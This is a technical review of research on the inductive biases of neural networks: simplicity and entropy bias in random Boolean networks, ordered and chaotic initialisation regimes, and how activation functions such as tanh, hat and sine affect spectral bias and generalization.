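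## Boolean networks whose bias weakens as the initial weights grow

Valle Pérez and colleagues found a strong simplicity bias in random ReLU networks with seven binary inputs. Later studies replaced ReLU with tanh or a similar S-shaped function. In those networks the bias weakened as the initial weights grew, and it could almost vanish in very deep ones.

### Probability and complexity

Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least frequent. The frequencies closely followed a Zipf law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank r:

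P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

The most common function then has a probability of about 1%, and the hundredth most common has one of about 0.01%. If the law holds for all 2^128 functions, P(f) spans about 39 orders of magnitude, but the largest sample could cover only ten of these. Gaussian and uniform weights of various sizes gave almost the same curve, as one would expect from ReLU's scaling property.

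Under this law, every doubling of rank adds 1/128 to the total probability. Rare functions are individually far less likely than common ones, but there are so many of them that the 10^19 most common functions together have only half the probability.

A second plot shows how probability depends on complexity. Each function is a dot, with its LZ complexity on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its probability on the vertical axis. The dots lie below a straight line that slopes downward:

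P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound comes from algorithmic information theory. If the rule that turns weights into functions is simple, a very probable function can be described briefly by giving the rule and the function's place among its most likely results, so the function cannot be complex. The argument shows that any bias a network has must favour simple functions, but it does not prove that a network has a bias.

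The line is an upper bound on probability, so a simple function can still be rare. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five input bits. The string 1001 repeated eight times represents the function that returns 1 when the last two bits are equal, and it has low LZ complexity. This function never appeared in 10^8 random draws of a tanh network whose prior otherwise resembles that of a ReLU network.

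Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained their ReLU network and found that its error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target function. For a larger test, they drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 photographs. They measured each labelling's complexity by its critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a differently labelled point nearby. Labellings with a low ratio were again more probable.

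### Low entropy in a perceptron

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that a bias exists in the simplest case. A perceptron is a network without hidden layers. Without a bias term, it returns 1 if w · x > 0 and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of inputs for which it returns 1. The entropy of the function is

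H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p = t / 2^n

It is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function that returns 0 and 1 equally often. By the theorem, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^−n, if positive and negative weights are equally likely.

The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. All 2^n combinations of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different t. With two inputs and a first weight larger than the second, the four cases are:

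| Sign of first weight | Sign of second weight | Inputs that give 1 | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 01, 10, 11 | 3 |
| + | − | 10, 11 | 2 |
| − | + | 01 | 1 |
| − | − | none | 0 |

A uniform distribution over t is far from a uniform distribution over functions. With seven inputs, the perceptron can compute one function with t = 0, which has probability 1/128, and seven with t = 1, which have an average probability of 1/896. There are many more functions with t near 64, and each of them has a much lower probability. If all Boolean functions of seven inputs were equally likely, the probability of t = 0 would be 2^−128.

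Low entropy also limits complexity. Mingard and colleagues show that any function can be written as a logical formula with fewer than 2n · min(t, 2^n − t) connectives, such as "and" and "or". But low complexity does not imply low entropy, because the function that copies one input bit is very simple and has the highest possible entropy.

The perceptron is also biased among functions with the same t. For t = 64, the seven most probable functions were those that copy a single bit. This bias was weaker with uniform than with Gaussian weights. Copying a bit requires one positive weight that exceeds the combined size of the other six, which must all be negative, and a Gaussian distribution produces such outliers more often. Direct calculation shows that a copying function is about 14 times as likely under Gaussian weights as under uniform ones.

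The scale of the weights has no effect here, because multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the sign of w · x. Scale does matter when there is a bias term. As the bias grows relative to the weights, it determines the output for every input, and the probability of each of the two constant functions approaches 1/2.

Mingard and colleagues also proved that, for any set of inputs, each ReLU layer added to an infinitely wide network lowers the average entropy of its functions unless the inputs have already become perfectly correlated. The theorem covers networks with no biases or large biases, but with small biases it applies only beyond a certain depth.

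The one exception found to the preference for low entropy was a perceptron without a bias term whose inputs were −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. It gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so it always outputs 1 for half of the 2^n inputs. Adding ReLU layers restored the preference.

### Ordered and chaotic regimes

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) calculated how the relation between two inputs changes from layer to layer in a wide random network. In a layer with N inputs, the weights have variance σ_w²/N and the biases have variance σ_b². For layers of equal width, σ_w = 1 is the Glorot scale, and σ_w corresponds to the factor α in *Neural Redshift*.

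The weighted sum h that enters a unit is approximately normal, with mean zero and some variance q. The next layer's variance is

q_new = σ_w² · E[φ(h)²] + σ_b²

where E is the average over h. In a tanh network, q settles at a fixed value, often within four layers. At that value, the effect of a layer on a small difference between two inputs depends on

χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(h)²]

χ is the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby signals. The network is in the ordered regime if χ is below 1 and in the chaotic regime if χ is above 1. For a network without biases, χ equals g from the previous section, generalized to signals whose variance is not 1.

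Near the boundary, the correlation between two inputs changes slowly from layer to layer. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) derives a depth scale for this change, which in the ordered regime is −1/ln χ layers. It is about 1.4 layers for χ = 0.5, 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and infinite at χ = 1. A deep network with χ near 1 can therefore keep inputs distinguishable without scrambling them.

#### Why tanh networks can be chaotic

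Without biases, a tanh network with σ_w below 1 shrinks every signal towards zero. The slope of tanh there is 1, so χ = σ_w² and the network is ordered. With σ_w above 1, the signals settle at a nonzero size. Larger weights push more units into the flat parts of tanh, which lowers the average squared slope, but σ_w² grows faster than that average falls, so χ increases. For large weights χ is roughly 0.53 · σ_w, and at σ_w = 8 it is about 4.5.

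The Gaussian Poincaré inequality implies that χ exceeds 1 for every σ_w above 1. For normally distributed h, the variance of φ(h) is at most q · E[φ′(h)²], with equality only if φ is a straight line. Because tanh is symmetric, φ(h) averages to zero and its variance is E[φ(h)²], which equals q/σ_w² without biases. Substituting this into the inequality, which is strict because tanh is not a straight line, gives χ > 1.

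Biases have the opposite effect: they make the signals of different inputs more alike, because they add the same number to each. With fixed biases, Poole and colleagues find that the correlation between two inputs in a deep network settles at 1 when the weights are small. As the weights grow, it settles at lower values, approaching 0 for very large weights. They also passed a circle of inputs through tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer. In the chaotic regime, the circle became a tangled curve whose curvature grew exponentially with depth but not with width.

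In a wide network, outputs with zero correlation are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Mingard and colleagues use this to show that a tanh network's prior over Boolean functions becomes uniform as width, depth and σ_w all go to infinity, so no simplicity bias remains. Each function of seven bits then has probability 2^−128.

#### Why ReLU networks behave differently

In a ReLU network without biases, the angle between two signals does not depend on σ_w. The average squared slope of ReLU is always 1/2, so χ = σ_w²/2, and each layer also multiplies q by σ_w²/2. Distances between signals and the lengths of those signals therefore scale by the same factor. This holds even when σ_w² is above 2, where χ exceeds 1 and the network appears to be in the chaotic regime.

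The calculation is short. Let two signals have correlation c and variances q₁ and q₂. ReLU passes positive factors through unchanged, so the covariance in the next layer is σ_w² · √(q₁q₂) · E[φ(z₁)φ(z₂)], where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation c. The two new variances are σ_w² · q₁/2 and σ_w² · q₂/2. Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product cancels σ_w, q₁ and q₂:

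c_new = 2 · E[φ(z₁)φ(z₂)] = (√(1 − c²) + c · (π − arccos c)) / π

The new correlation is never lower than the old one. The table shows the correlation between two inputs that start out uncorrelated, and the probability that a random network without biases gives them the same yes-or-no answer.

| Hidden ReLU layers | Correlation | Probability of the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
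| 2 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

This is why adding ReLU layers lowers the entropy. As more pairs of inputs produce the same output, the function comes closer to a constant, and larger weights do not prevent this.

### A flat spectrum on the Boolean cube

*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) examines whether the bias found by Valle Pérez and colleagues holds for every architecture. Yang and Salman repeated the sampling experiment with 10,000 random networks per setting, each with two hidden layers of 40 units and inputs of −1 and 1. They compared ReLU with erf, an S-shaped function very similar to tanh. One function made up more than 10% of the ReLU sample, whereas no function appeared twice in the erf sample with σ_w² = 4.

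A sample of 10,000 is too small to show that a bias has disappeared, because even a function with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in it twice. Yang and Salman therefore calculated the prior for infinitely wide networks. In such a network, the outputs for all inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. A kernel K(x, y) gives the covariance of the outputs for inputs x and y, and it determines the whole prior.

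For inputs of −1 and 1, one can write any function as a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the input bits. The number of bits in the product is the parity's degree. Degree 0 is the constant function, degree 1 copies a bit, and with seven inputs degree 7 is the parity of the whole string. Yang and Salman prove that these parities are the eigenfunctions of the kernel, and that the eigenvalue μ_k depends only on the degree k. A random network then computes

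f(x) = Σ_S √μ_k · ω_S · (product of the bits in S)

where S runs over all 128 subsets of the bits, k is the size of S, and the ω_S are independent standard normal variables. The eigenvalue μ_k is the average squared weight of one parity of degree k.

The complexity measure here is degree, which is closely related to sensitivity. For a function with values −1 and 1, the average sensitivity equals the average degree of its parities, with each parity weighted by its squared coefficient.

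The spectra differed greatly:

| Activation | Hidden layers | σ_w² | σ_b² | Where the variance lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 2 | over 80% in the constant function |
| erf | 2 | up to 4 | 0 | mostly degree 1, less so for larger σ_w² |
| erf | 32 | 4 | 0 | equally in all parities of odd degree |

Because erf is an odd function and the 32-layer erf network has no biases, opposite inputs always get opposite outputs, which rules out parities of even degree. The network otherwise produces white noise, with all 2^64 Boolean functions that satisfy this restriction equally likely.

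This result requires depth. Even with unlimited weights, when erf becomes a step function, each layer only reduces the correlation between two inputs from c to (2/π) · arcsin c. Two seven-bit inputs that differ in one bit start with a correlation of 0.71, which falls to 0.34 after two layers and 0.01 after ten. A network with two hidden layers therefore keeps some bias toward giving similar inputs the same answer, however large its weights.

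The ReLU and erf rows in the table differ partly because the ReLU network had large biases and these erf networks had none. For a ReLU network without biases, the correlation formula puts only about 51% of the variance in the constant function. The activation also matters, since an erf network without biases puts none there.

One kind of bias remains in every case. Yang and Salman prove that for any MLP

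μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

They call this a weak spectral simplicity bias. On average, a parity never gets more variance than one of lower degree, as long as both degrees are even or both are odd. But the eigenvalues can be equal under the theorem, as they are in the 32-layer network. The theorem also compares individual parities, and there are more of them at middle degrees. In the 32-layer network, 35 of the 64 odd parities have degree 3, so more than half of the variance is at degree 3 and only 7/64 is at degree 1.

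The theorem also applies to the neural tangent kernel, which describes training in the lazy regime. This kernel usually gives high degrees a larger share of the variance than the kernel of the untrained network does. Yang and Salman tested its predictions by training ReLU networks on polynomials of 128 input bits. The depth that gave the lowest error on held-out data increased with the polynomial's degree, and further layers increased the error. This result is compatible with the theorem on entropy. As ReLU layers are added, the constant function's share of the variance keeps growing, while the share of a higher degree first rises and then falls. Yang and Salman acknowledge that the kernel and the error were only roughly related.

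### Weakening the bias of a tanh network

According to Mingard and colleagues in their paper on Occam's razor, researchers who had studied ReLU networks could not change the simplicity bias much, so it was hard to show that the bias, and not some other property of the networks, caused good generalization. Tanh networks made it possible to change the bias.

The researchers used an MLP with seven binary inputs, ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units and Gaussian weights, with σ_w between 1 and 8. They drew 10^8 sets of weights for each setting. They call σ_w the standard deviation of the weights, but the network with σ_w = 1 is ordered, as they describe it, only if one also divides σ_w by the square root of the layer's width, as Poole and colleagues do.

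At σ_w = 1, the prior was nearly identical to that of a ReLU network and followed the Zipf law. The bias weakened as σ_w increased. With ten layers and σ_w = 4 or 8, no function appeared more than once in 10^8 draws. In a ReLU network, changing σ_w had almost no effect.

Even the σ_w = 8 network retains a strong bias when measured by P(f). Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as an average function. They could not measure this directly. According to their preprint, they extrapolated the probability of each complexity level and divided it by an estimate of the number of functions at that level. Networks with four or five inputs, which have few enough functions to sample much more fully, showed the same pattern.

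A factor of 10^25 is about 2^83, but the number of functions grows by a factor of roughly 2^128 from the lowest complexity to the highest, so the bias is too weak to offset this growth. P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K, is nearly flat at σ_w = 1 but rises steeply with K at σ_w = 8, so a random network with large weights almost always computes a complex function.

#### Error and target complexity

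To see how the prior affects learning, Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. They stopped training once a network fitted all its training examples, and did this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function.

On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ_w = 8 network. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex ones. The function learned most often at σ_w = 1 was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target.

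According to their preprint, Mingard and colleagues made the targets for this comparison by shuffling strings with various numbers of ones and sorting the results by LZ complexity. A shuffled string is unlikely to have a regular pattern, so the simple targets were mostly strings with very few ones or very few zeros. A network could do well on them merely by preferring nearly constant functions. Further tests used repeated patterns, which are simple but more balanced. Given 100 of the 128 outputs, the σ_w = 1 network generalized well on the function that compares the last two bits, and even on parity. But with five input bits and 16 training examples, it did worse than chance on parity.

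Another experiment shows that a limit on complexity can produce generalization without a neural network. With 100 of the 128 outputs known, 2^28 functions remain possible, few enough to list. Mingard and colleagues considered a learner that picks at random among those no more complex than a set maximum. Its error was lowest when the maximum equalled the target's complexity, and grew roughly linearly as the maximum rose above that. Raising the maximum made little difference for the σ_w = 1 network, because it seldom learned a complex function anyway.

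#### Predicting what training finds

Mingard and colleagues then tried to predict the complexity of the learned functions from the prior alone. Bayes' rule multiplies P(f) by the function's chance of fitting the training set. A function that differs from the target on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For m = 64, this probability is about 4% if ε is 0.05, but less than one in a million if ε is 0.2.

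They could not add up this product over all 2^128 functions, so they grouped the functions by complexity and used an approximation:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) · average of (1 − ε)^m

The average covers only the five functions of complexity K closest to the target. To find them, the researchers checked all functions that differ from the target on up to five inputs, and a sample of more distant ones. This second factor depends on the target and the amount of data but not on the network, so any difference between the predictions for σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 comes from P(K).

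The predictions matched the main features of the trained networks' complexity distributions for targets of low, medium and high complexity and for training sets of 32, 64 and 100 examples. Using one function or 50 in place of five changed little. The match is good evidence that the prior carries over into training, but two methods could produce the same distribution of complexities and still differ in how often they find a particular function.

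Mingard and colleagues also compared the predictions with a closer approximation to Bayesian sampling. They trained only the last layer of networks with 16,384 units per layer, keeping all other weights frozen at their random values. The resulting distributions again resembled those of smaller networks with every layer trained.

### Images

Mingard and colleagues repeated the experiment on images, using tanh networks with up to ten layers of 200 units. They trained each network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 until it fitted every example. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth, both of which move the network further into the chaotic regime.

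For images, the researchers measured complexity by the critical sample ratio. Random networks with σ_w = 2 produced more complex functions than those with σ_w = 1. They made the target more complex by replacing the labels of 25% or 50% of the training images with random ones. The advantage of the σ_w = 1 network then shrank, as it had for complex Boolean targets. The researchers could not calculate the Bayesian prediction for images, so the evidence for a common explanation is the similar pattern.

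### What else changes with σ_w

The experiments on σ_w keep the architecture, activation function, data and training method the same, so none of these can explain why the networks with larger weights generalize worse. But σ_w affects more than the prior.

It also sets the size of the gradients. At χ = 4.5, the expected squared gradient grows by a factor of more than three million over ten layers, and the gradient for a single example can change abruptly after a small step. Larger initial weights also need a smaller relative change to alter the output. A network may then fit its training examples while keeping much of its initial function on other inputs, and at σ_w = 8 the initial function is almost always complex.

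The match with the Bayesian prediction does not rule this out, because the initial function is itself drawn from the prior. One could separate the two explanations by starting a σ_w = 8 network from a rare set of weights that computes a simple function. The learned function should still usually be complex if it mainly reflects the prior, but simpler if it mainly reflects the starting point.

The initial scale of the bias terms, σ_b, may also change with σ_w. The preprint by Mingard and colleagues gives σ_b as 0, 0.1σ_w or 0.2σ_w in different experiments, and they report that the choice made no substantial difference. In theory, it could affect how often a chaotic network is nearly constant. At σ_w = 8, the equations of Poole and colleagues give a correlation of 0 between different inputs in a very deep network without bias terms, but about 0.13 with σ_b = 0.2σ_w.

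Changing σ_w also does not show which kind of simplicity helps, because LZ complexity, entropy and the length of the shortest logical formula in a standard form all shifted in the same direction between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8.

The experiments mostly test a weaker bias than usual. Mingard and colleagues call the σ_w = 8 network artificial, and they could not make the bias much stronger than it is at σ_w = 1. Their results therefore don't show whether a stronger bias would improve generalization on simple targets or prevent networks from learning complex ones.

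## Replacing ReLU in networks that are then trained

Changing the activation function affects trained networks as well as untrained ones. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) replaced ReLU with a triangular function and found that high frequencies no longer took longer to learn than low ones. In two studies led by Damien Teney, several activations were more accurate than ReLU on new inputs in tasks that need a complex function, but ReLU stayed close to the best on image classification. Many of these experiments changed the weight scale along with the activation, which makes it harder to tell which of the two mattered.

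### The hat function

The hat function is a triangle of height 1:

Hat(z) = z for z between 0 and 1, 2 − z for z between 1 and 2, and 0 elsewhere

A ReLU unit affects the network's output everywhere on one side of its crease, while a hat unit affects it only within a strip that narrows as the unit's input weights grow.

To see what this does to training, Hong and colleagues analysed a network with one input between 0 and 1 and one hidden layer of n units:

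f(x) = Σ a_i · φ(x − i/n)

The inner weights stay fixed at 1 and the biases are evenly spaced, so training changes only the output weights a_i. The loss is half the squared difference between f and the target, integrated from 0 to 1. Its curvature depends on the matrix

M_ij = ∫ φ(x − i/n) · φ(x − j/n) dx

This is the mass matrix, a term from the finite element method, which engineers use to approximate functions by simple pieces. The eigenvectors of M split the network's error into components that gradient descent reduces independently. With the step size set to 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, each step multiplies a component with eigenvalue λ by

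1 − λ/λ_max

For ReLU, the components with large eigenvalues are smooth functions and those with small eigenvalues oscillate rapidly. If k = 1 is the smoothest component, the k-th eigenvalue is about 1/k⁴ of the largest. (The theorem in the main text of the paper, λ_n/λ_j ~ n⁴/j⁴ with eigenvalues in increasing order, attaches the ratios to the wrong components. The proof in the appendix gives the order used here.) With n = 100 units, the law gives these training times:

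| Component | Eigenvalue relative to the largest | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd smoothest | 1/16 | 11 |
| 10th smoothest | 1/10,000 | 7,000 |
| 100th smoothest | 1/100,000,000 | 70 million |

The law leaves out constant factors, so the times found by direct calculation are two to seven times as long, but they rise just as steeply. This steep rise is an example of spectral bias. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows as n⁴, so a wider network has a stronger bias. Hong and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 500, 2,000 and 8,000 units and saw the predicted increase in bias with width.

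The hat functions are Hat(nx − i), so each triangle spans two grid intervals. At any width, all eigenvalues then lie within a factor of six of each other, and every component of the error halves within four steps.

Both networks can compute exactly the same functions, namely those that start at 0 and run in straight lines between the grid points. They differ only in how the weights produce a function. A hat is a combination of three ReLUs:

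Hat(z) = ReLU(z) − 2 · ReLU(z − 1) + ReLU(z − 2)

Changing one output weight of the ReLU network changes the function's slope everywhere to the right of a kink. To raise the function at a single grid point, gradient descent has to change three weights in the proportions 1, −2 and 1, and it learns such combinations slowly. In the hat network, it only has to change one weight.

The same eigenvalues also describe the untrained network. If the output weights are independent random numbers of equal variance, the average squared size of each component is proportional to its eigenvalue. A ReLU network with such weights is therefore smooth, while a hat network is close to white noise at the resolution of the grid. In this model, the network is slow to learn the components that are small before training.

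However, the hat activation removes the spectral bias only in combination with large inner weights. Hat(nx − i) has an inner weight of n, while the ReLU network has inner weights of 1. With an inner weight of 1, the input x − i/n never exceeds 1, so it never reaches the hat's downward slope, and the hat equals ReLU on the whole interval. The hat network would then have the same mass matrix and the same spectral bias as the ReLU network.

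### Fitting a sum of sines

Hong and colleagues tested the prediction on networks in which training changes all the weights. The target was

u(x) = sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x

on 201 points between −π and π. Each network had one hidden layer of 8,000 units and learned with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. At each of the three frequencies, the researchers tracked the error relative to the size of that frequency in the target.

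With ReLU and tanh, the error at frequency 1 fell well before the error at frequency 5. With the hat function, the errors at all three frequencies fell at about the same rate. The results were similar with 3,000 units and with SGD in place of Adam.

But the ReLU and tanh networks started with weights and biases of standard deviation 0.1, and the hat network with 0.8. At 0.1, the input to a hidden unit has a standard deviation of at most 0.33 on this interval. Even at the edges, the input exceeds 1 in only about one unit in 800, so a hat network started at 0.1 would begin as almost exactly a ReLU network. At 0.8, about 35% of units have inputs above 1 at the edges. The difference matters less for ReLU because of its scaling property. A hat network started at 0.1 and a tanh network started at 0.8 would be useful comparisons, but both are missing.

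Other experiments in the paper have the same problem. One fitted six-layer networks to a sum of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The ReLU network had a training loss of about 10⁻³ after 80,000 passes through the data, while the hat networks reached 10⁻²² after 800. The 256-unit hat network had initial weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about nine times the Glorot scale for its hidden layers. In fits of two- and three-dimensional functions, both networks had the same initial weights, but the hat network's activation was Hat(100z), which has the same effect as multiplying the weights and biases entering each unit by 100.

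The paper's best evidence that the activation itself matters comes from fitting a grayscale photograph, which is a fairer comparison. Both networks had three hidden layers and started from weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. Apart from the activation, they differed only in the learning rate, which halved every 1,000 passes for the hat network and every 4,000 for the ReLU network. The hat network reproduced the fine detail, while the ReLU network blurred it. If the pixel coordinates ran from 0 to 1, as is common, the inputs to the hidden units were initially far too small to reach the peak of the hat, so both networks started out computing the same kind of function. The difference in detail must then have arisen during training, as the weights grew and inputs reached the hat's downward slope.

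A network that learns high frequencies quickly also fits high-frequency noise quickly. Hong and colleagues added a weak, higher-frequency wave to a smooth target as noise and measured the error against the clean target. With ReLU and noise of high enough frequency, this error dipped early in training, when the network had learned the target but little of the noise, and then rose. With the hat function, the error curve looked much the same for every noise frequency. Stopping early can therefore filter out high-frequency noise in a ReLU network, but not in a network that learns all frequencies at the same rate, because it learns the noise along with the target.

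The researchers also trained networks to tell two handwritten digits apart. Ordinary frequencies are of little use for images with hundreds of pixels, so they used the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel, which assigns high similarity to nearby images. Eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues change quickly between similar images, so they serve as the high frequencies. The hat network had fitted all the eigenfunctions by step 200, while the ReLU network was still slow to fit those with small eigenvalues.

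### Why reports on tanh and sine disagree

Hong and colleagues conclude that tanh networks have a spectral bias. But Yang and Salman found a flat spectrum for deep networks with large weights and the erf activation function, which is very similar to tanh. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues trained tanh networks on images and found that the networks learned low or high frequencies depending on their initial weights.

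These results are compatible if we account for the size of the units' inputs. In the fit of three sines, those inputs had a standard deviation of at most 0.33, a range in which tanh is nearly linear (tanh(0.33) is about 0.32). A single hidden layer of such units therefore starts out close to linear, and its weights have to grow before it can produce a wave of frequency 5. A tanh network with large weights and several layers is complex from the start. So any claim about whether tanh has a simplicity bias should specify the weight scale, the depth and the range of the inputs.

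Multiples of the Glorot scale do not reliably indicate how nonlinear the units are here. For a layer with one input and 8,000 outputs, the Glorot standard deviation is 0.016, so a standard deviation of 0.1 is six times as large. The units are still nearly linear at 0.1 because each has just one input.

Sine networks present the same puzzle. They are among the most complex networks when weights are sampled at random, but Hong and colleagues found a clear spectral bias when they trained one on the three sines, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 0.8. A sine unit with input weight w produces a wave of frequency |w|. At this scale, only one or two of the 8,000 units would start with a frequency above 3, and almost certainly none above 5. The network starts with many units near frequency 1 but has to develop the higher frequencies during training.

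The hat network in that comparison started at the same weight scale and showed no bias, so weight scale can't explain the whole difference between hat and sine. The corners of the hat's triangle contain high frequencies even when the triangle is wide, whereas a sine unit contains only one frequency.

### Sine and Gaussian networks for images

Practitioners working on implicit neural representations were already choosing activations to suit high frequencies before most of this research. An implicit neural representation is a network that stores a single image or 3D shape by mapping the coordinates of a point to, for example, the brightness of the image there. The output must change abruptly at sharp edges, and ReLU networks tend to blur them. The usual replacements for ReLU include sine, Gaussian and wavelet activations (a wavelet is a short burst of waves). Sine networks date back to at least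 1988, and a 2020 version called SIREN made them popular for images.

SIREN needs carefully chosen initial weights. Teney and colleagues suggest that these weights work because they match the complexity the network is biased towards to the frequencies in natural images. To illustrate this, they trained networks with three layers of 64 units on the incomplete photograph described earlier and compared how they filled in the missing pixels. ReLU-like networks smoothed out detail and tended to produce large, even areas, although they could produce a sharp edge where the training pixels required one. With tanh, Gaussian and sine units, larger initial weights led to more high-frequency detail, much of which was not in the photograph.

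A second image is the sum of two perpendicular waves, one with twice the frequency of the other. The training set contains only the pixels at its peaks and troughs, so many different functions pass through those points. ReLU networks learned smooth functions at every weight scale, while sine networks tended to learn functions with higher frequencies.

Here the goal is to memorize one image, so a preference for high frequencies is often useful. The harder case is predicting labels for inputs the network has never seen.

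### Modulo addition

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues designed a task whose target frequency they could adjust. The input is a list of integers from 0 to 15, and the network has to predict whether the remainder of their sum divided by M is at most M/2. They used M = 10, 7 and 4. As one of the integers runs through its 16 values, the correct answer goes through 1.6, 2.3 and 4 cycles, respectively.

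The networks had four layers of 128 units. A ReLU network solved only the version with M = 10. On the other two versions, it fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs.

For the other activations, the researchers placed a constant α in front of each activation:

φ(α · (Wx + b))

A larger α raises the complexity of the untrained network, as do larger weights and biases. Teney and colleagues used a larger α instead of larger weights to avoid side effects on training.

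Some of the tanh, Gaussian and sine networks solved all three versions with a well-chosen α. The best value rose with the frequency of the target. For Gaussian networks, the peak of a curve fitted to accuracy as a function of α moved to higher α as M went from 10 to 7 to 4. This shift is stronger evidence than the success of any single network, because if a large α merely made training easier, the same value should have been best for every target.

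Some activations failed at every value of α, so Teney and colleagues conclude that matching the target's complexity helps generalization but does not guarantee it.

A larger α also raises the effective learning rate, because when Adam changes a weight by a given amount, the input to the activation moves α times as far. In a later study, the researchers divided the learning rate by α when they tuned tanh this way, but they do not report doing so for modulo addition. A larger step size alone would not obviously explain why the best α depends on M, but it could affect where the peaks lie.

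### Digits with a color shortcut

Teney and colleagues tested whether the activation affects a network's reliance on easy cues, using images of handwritten digits with a strip of uniform gray added to each. The label was the digit's value, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The shade of gray (which they call the color) was proportional to the label, except in 3% of the training images, where it was random. A network could do well in training by using the shade, which is a linear function of the input, or by recognizing the digit, which is much harder.

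The networks were two-layer MLPs of 64 units with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations and a range of values for α. After training, each network was evaluated on two test sets, one in which only the digit predicted the label and one in which only the shade did.

With a small α, the networks relied on the shade. They did best on the digit test at an intermediate α. At larger values, performance on the digits fell, most quickly with sine units, whose complexity before training also rose fastest. This pattern fits the idea that each target matches a particular level of preferred complexity, low for the shade and medium for the digits.

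The paper reports 1 minus the average absolute error as "accuracy" and treats 0.5 as chance. But a network that always output 0.5 would score about 0.72, and one that relied entirely on a randomized shade would score about 0.63. A network could therefore score modestly higher on the digit test just by relying less on the shade, without recognizing digits any better.

### Activations learned for a task

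Tuning α explores only a few families of functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead used an algorithm to find the shape of the activation function. They represented the function as a spline made of straight segments joining about 50 points between −5 and 5. The algorithm can move each point up or down freely, so the result can be smooth, jagged or wavy.

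The search has two nested loops:

1. Draw new random weights and split the data at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Train the network on the training part for a number of steps, with the activation held fixed.
3. Adjust the activation to reduce the error on the validation part.
4. Repeat with one more training step than before, until validation performance gets worse.

The new weights and new split in each round keep the activation from adapting to one network. The researchers ran the search several times with different settings and kept the activation that did best on validation data. They then froze it and trained a new network in the ordinary way, with the learning rate and other settings they had tuned for ReLU.

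They measured complexity by total variation. They took 200 straight lines between pairs of training examples and, for each one, subtracted from the output the linear function that matches it at both ends. They then added up how much the remainder rose and fell, so a linear function scores 0. This measure agreed closely with Fourier complexity.

#### Image classification and regression

On four standard image classification datasets (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs), learned activations improved on ReLU only slightly, if at all, in MLPs. Starting the search from ReLU produced a curve much like GELU, while starting from a flat line produced a wavelet that worked about as well. ReLU and GELU are therefore close to one of several good solutions.

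The researchers then used the same images for regression. Here the network outputs a single number, which should equal the number of the class, and the answer counts as correct if that class number is the nearest one. The images contain the same information as before, but the function is more complex. A network that is unsure between a 1 and a 9 can give each class some probability in classification, whereas in regression a compromise would be a 5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for MLPs with four hidden layers:

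| Dataset | ReLU | Activation learned on this dataset | Activation learned on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7 | 79.7 | 76.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| SVHN | 42.9 | 54.1 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1 | 22.6 | 17.4 |

The activation learned on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on MNIST to 57.6%, so an activation that improves accuracy on one dataset can reduce it on another. The activation learned on all four datasets beat ReLU only on the two harder ones.

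The more complex regression networks were more accurate, but the classification networks showed no such relation. Teney and colleagues take the correlation in regression as evidence that the learned activations helped by overcoming ReLU's simplicity bias. The networks could also be more complex because they are more accurate, since a network that fits a jagged target well has to be jagged itself. On SVHN, networks with learned activations and with ReLU reached different accuracies at the same complexity, so something besides complexity affected accuracy.

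With one hidden layer on Fashion-MNIST regression, ReLU reached 53.1% and the learned activation 57.2%. In a control experiment, an activation optimized only to fit the training data reached 56.7%. Most of the gain may therefore come from fitting the training data better, and only a little from selecting for generalization.

#### Tabular data

Neural networks have traditionally been weak on tables that mix different kinds of columns, such as dates, prices and categories. Decision trees, which split the data on one column at a time, often do better. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, and ReLU networks are slow to learn such jumps.

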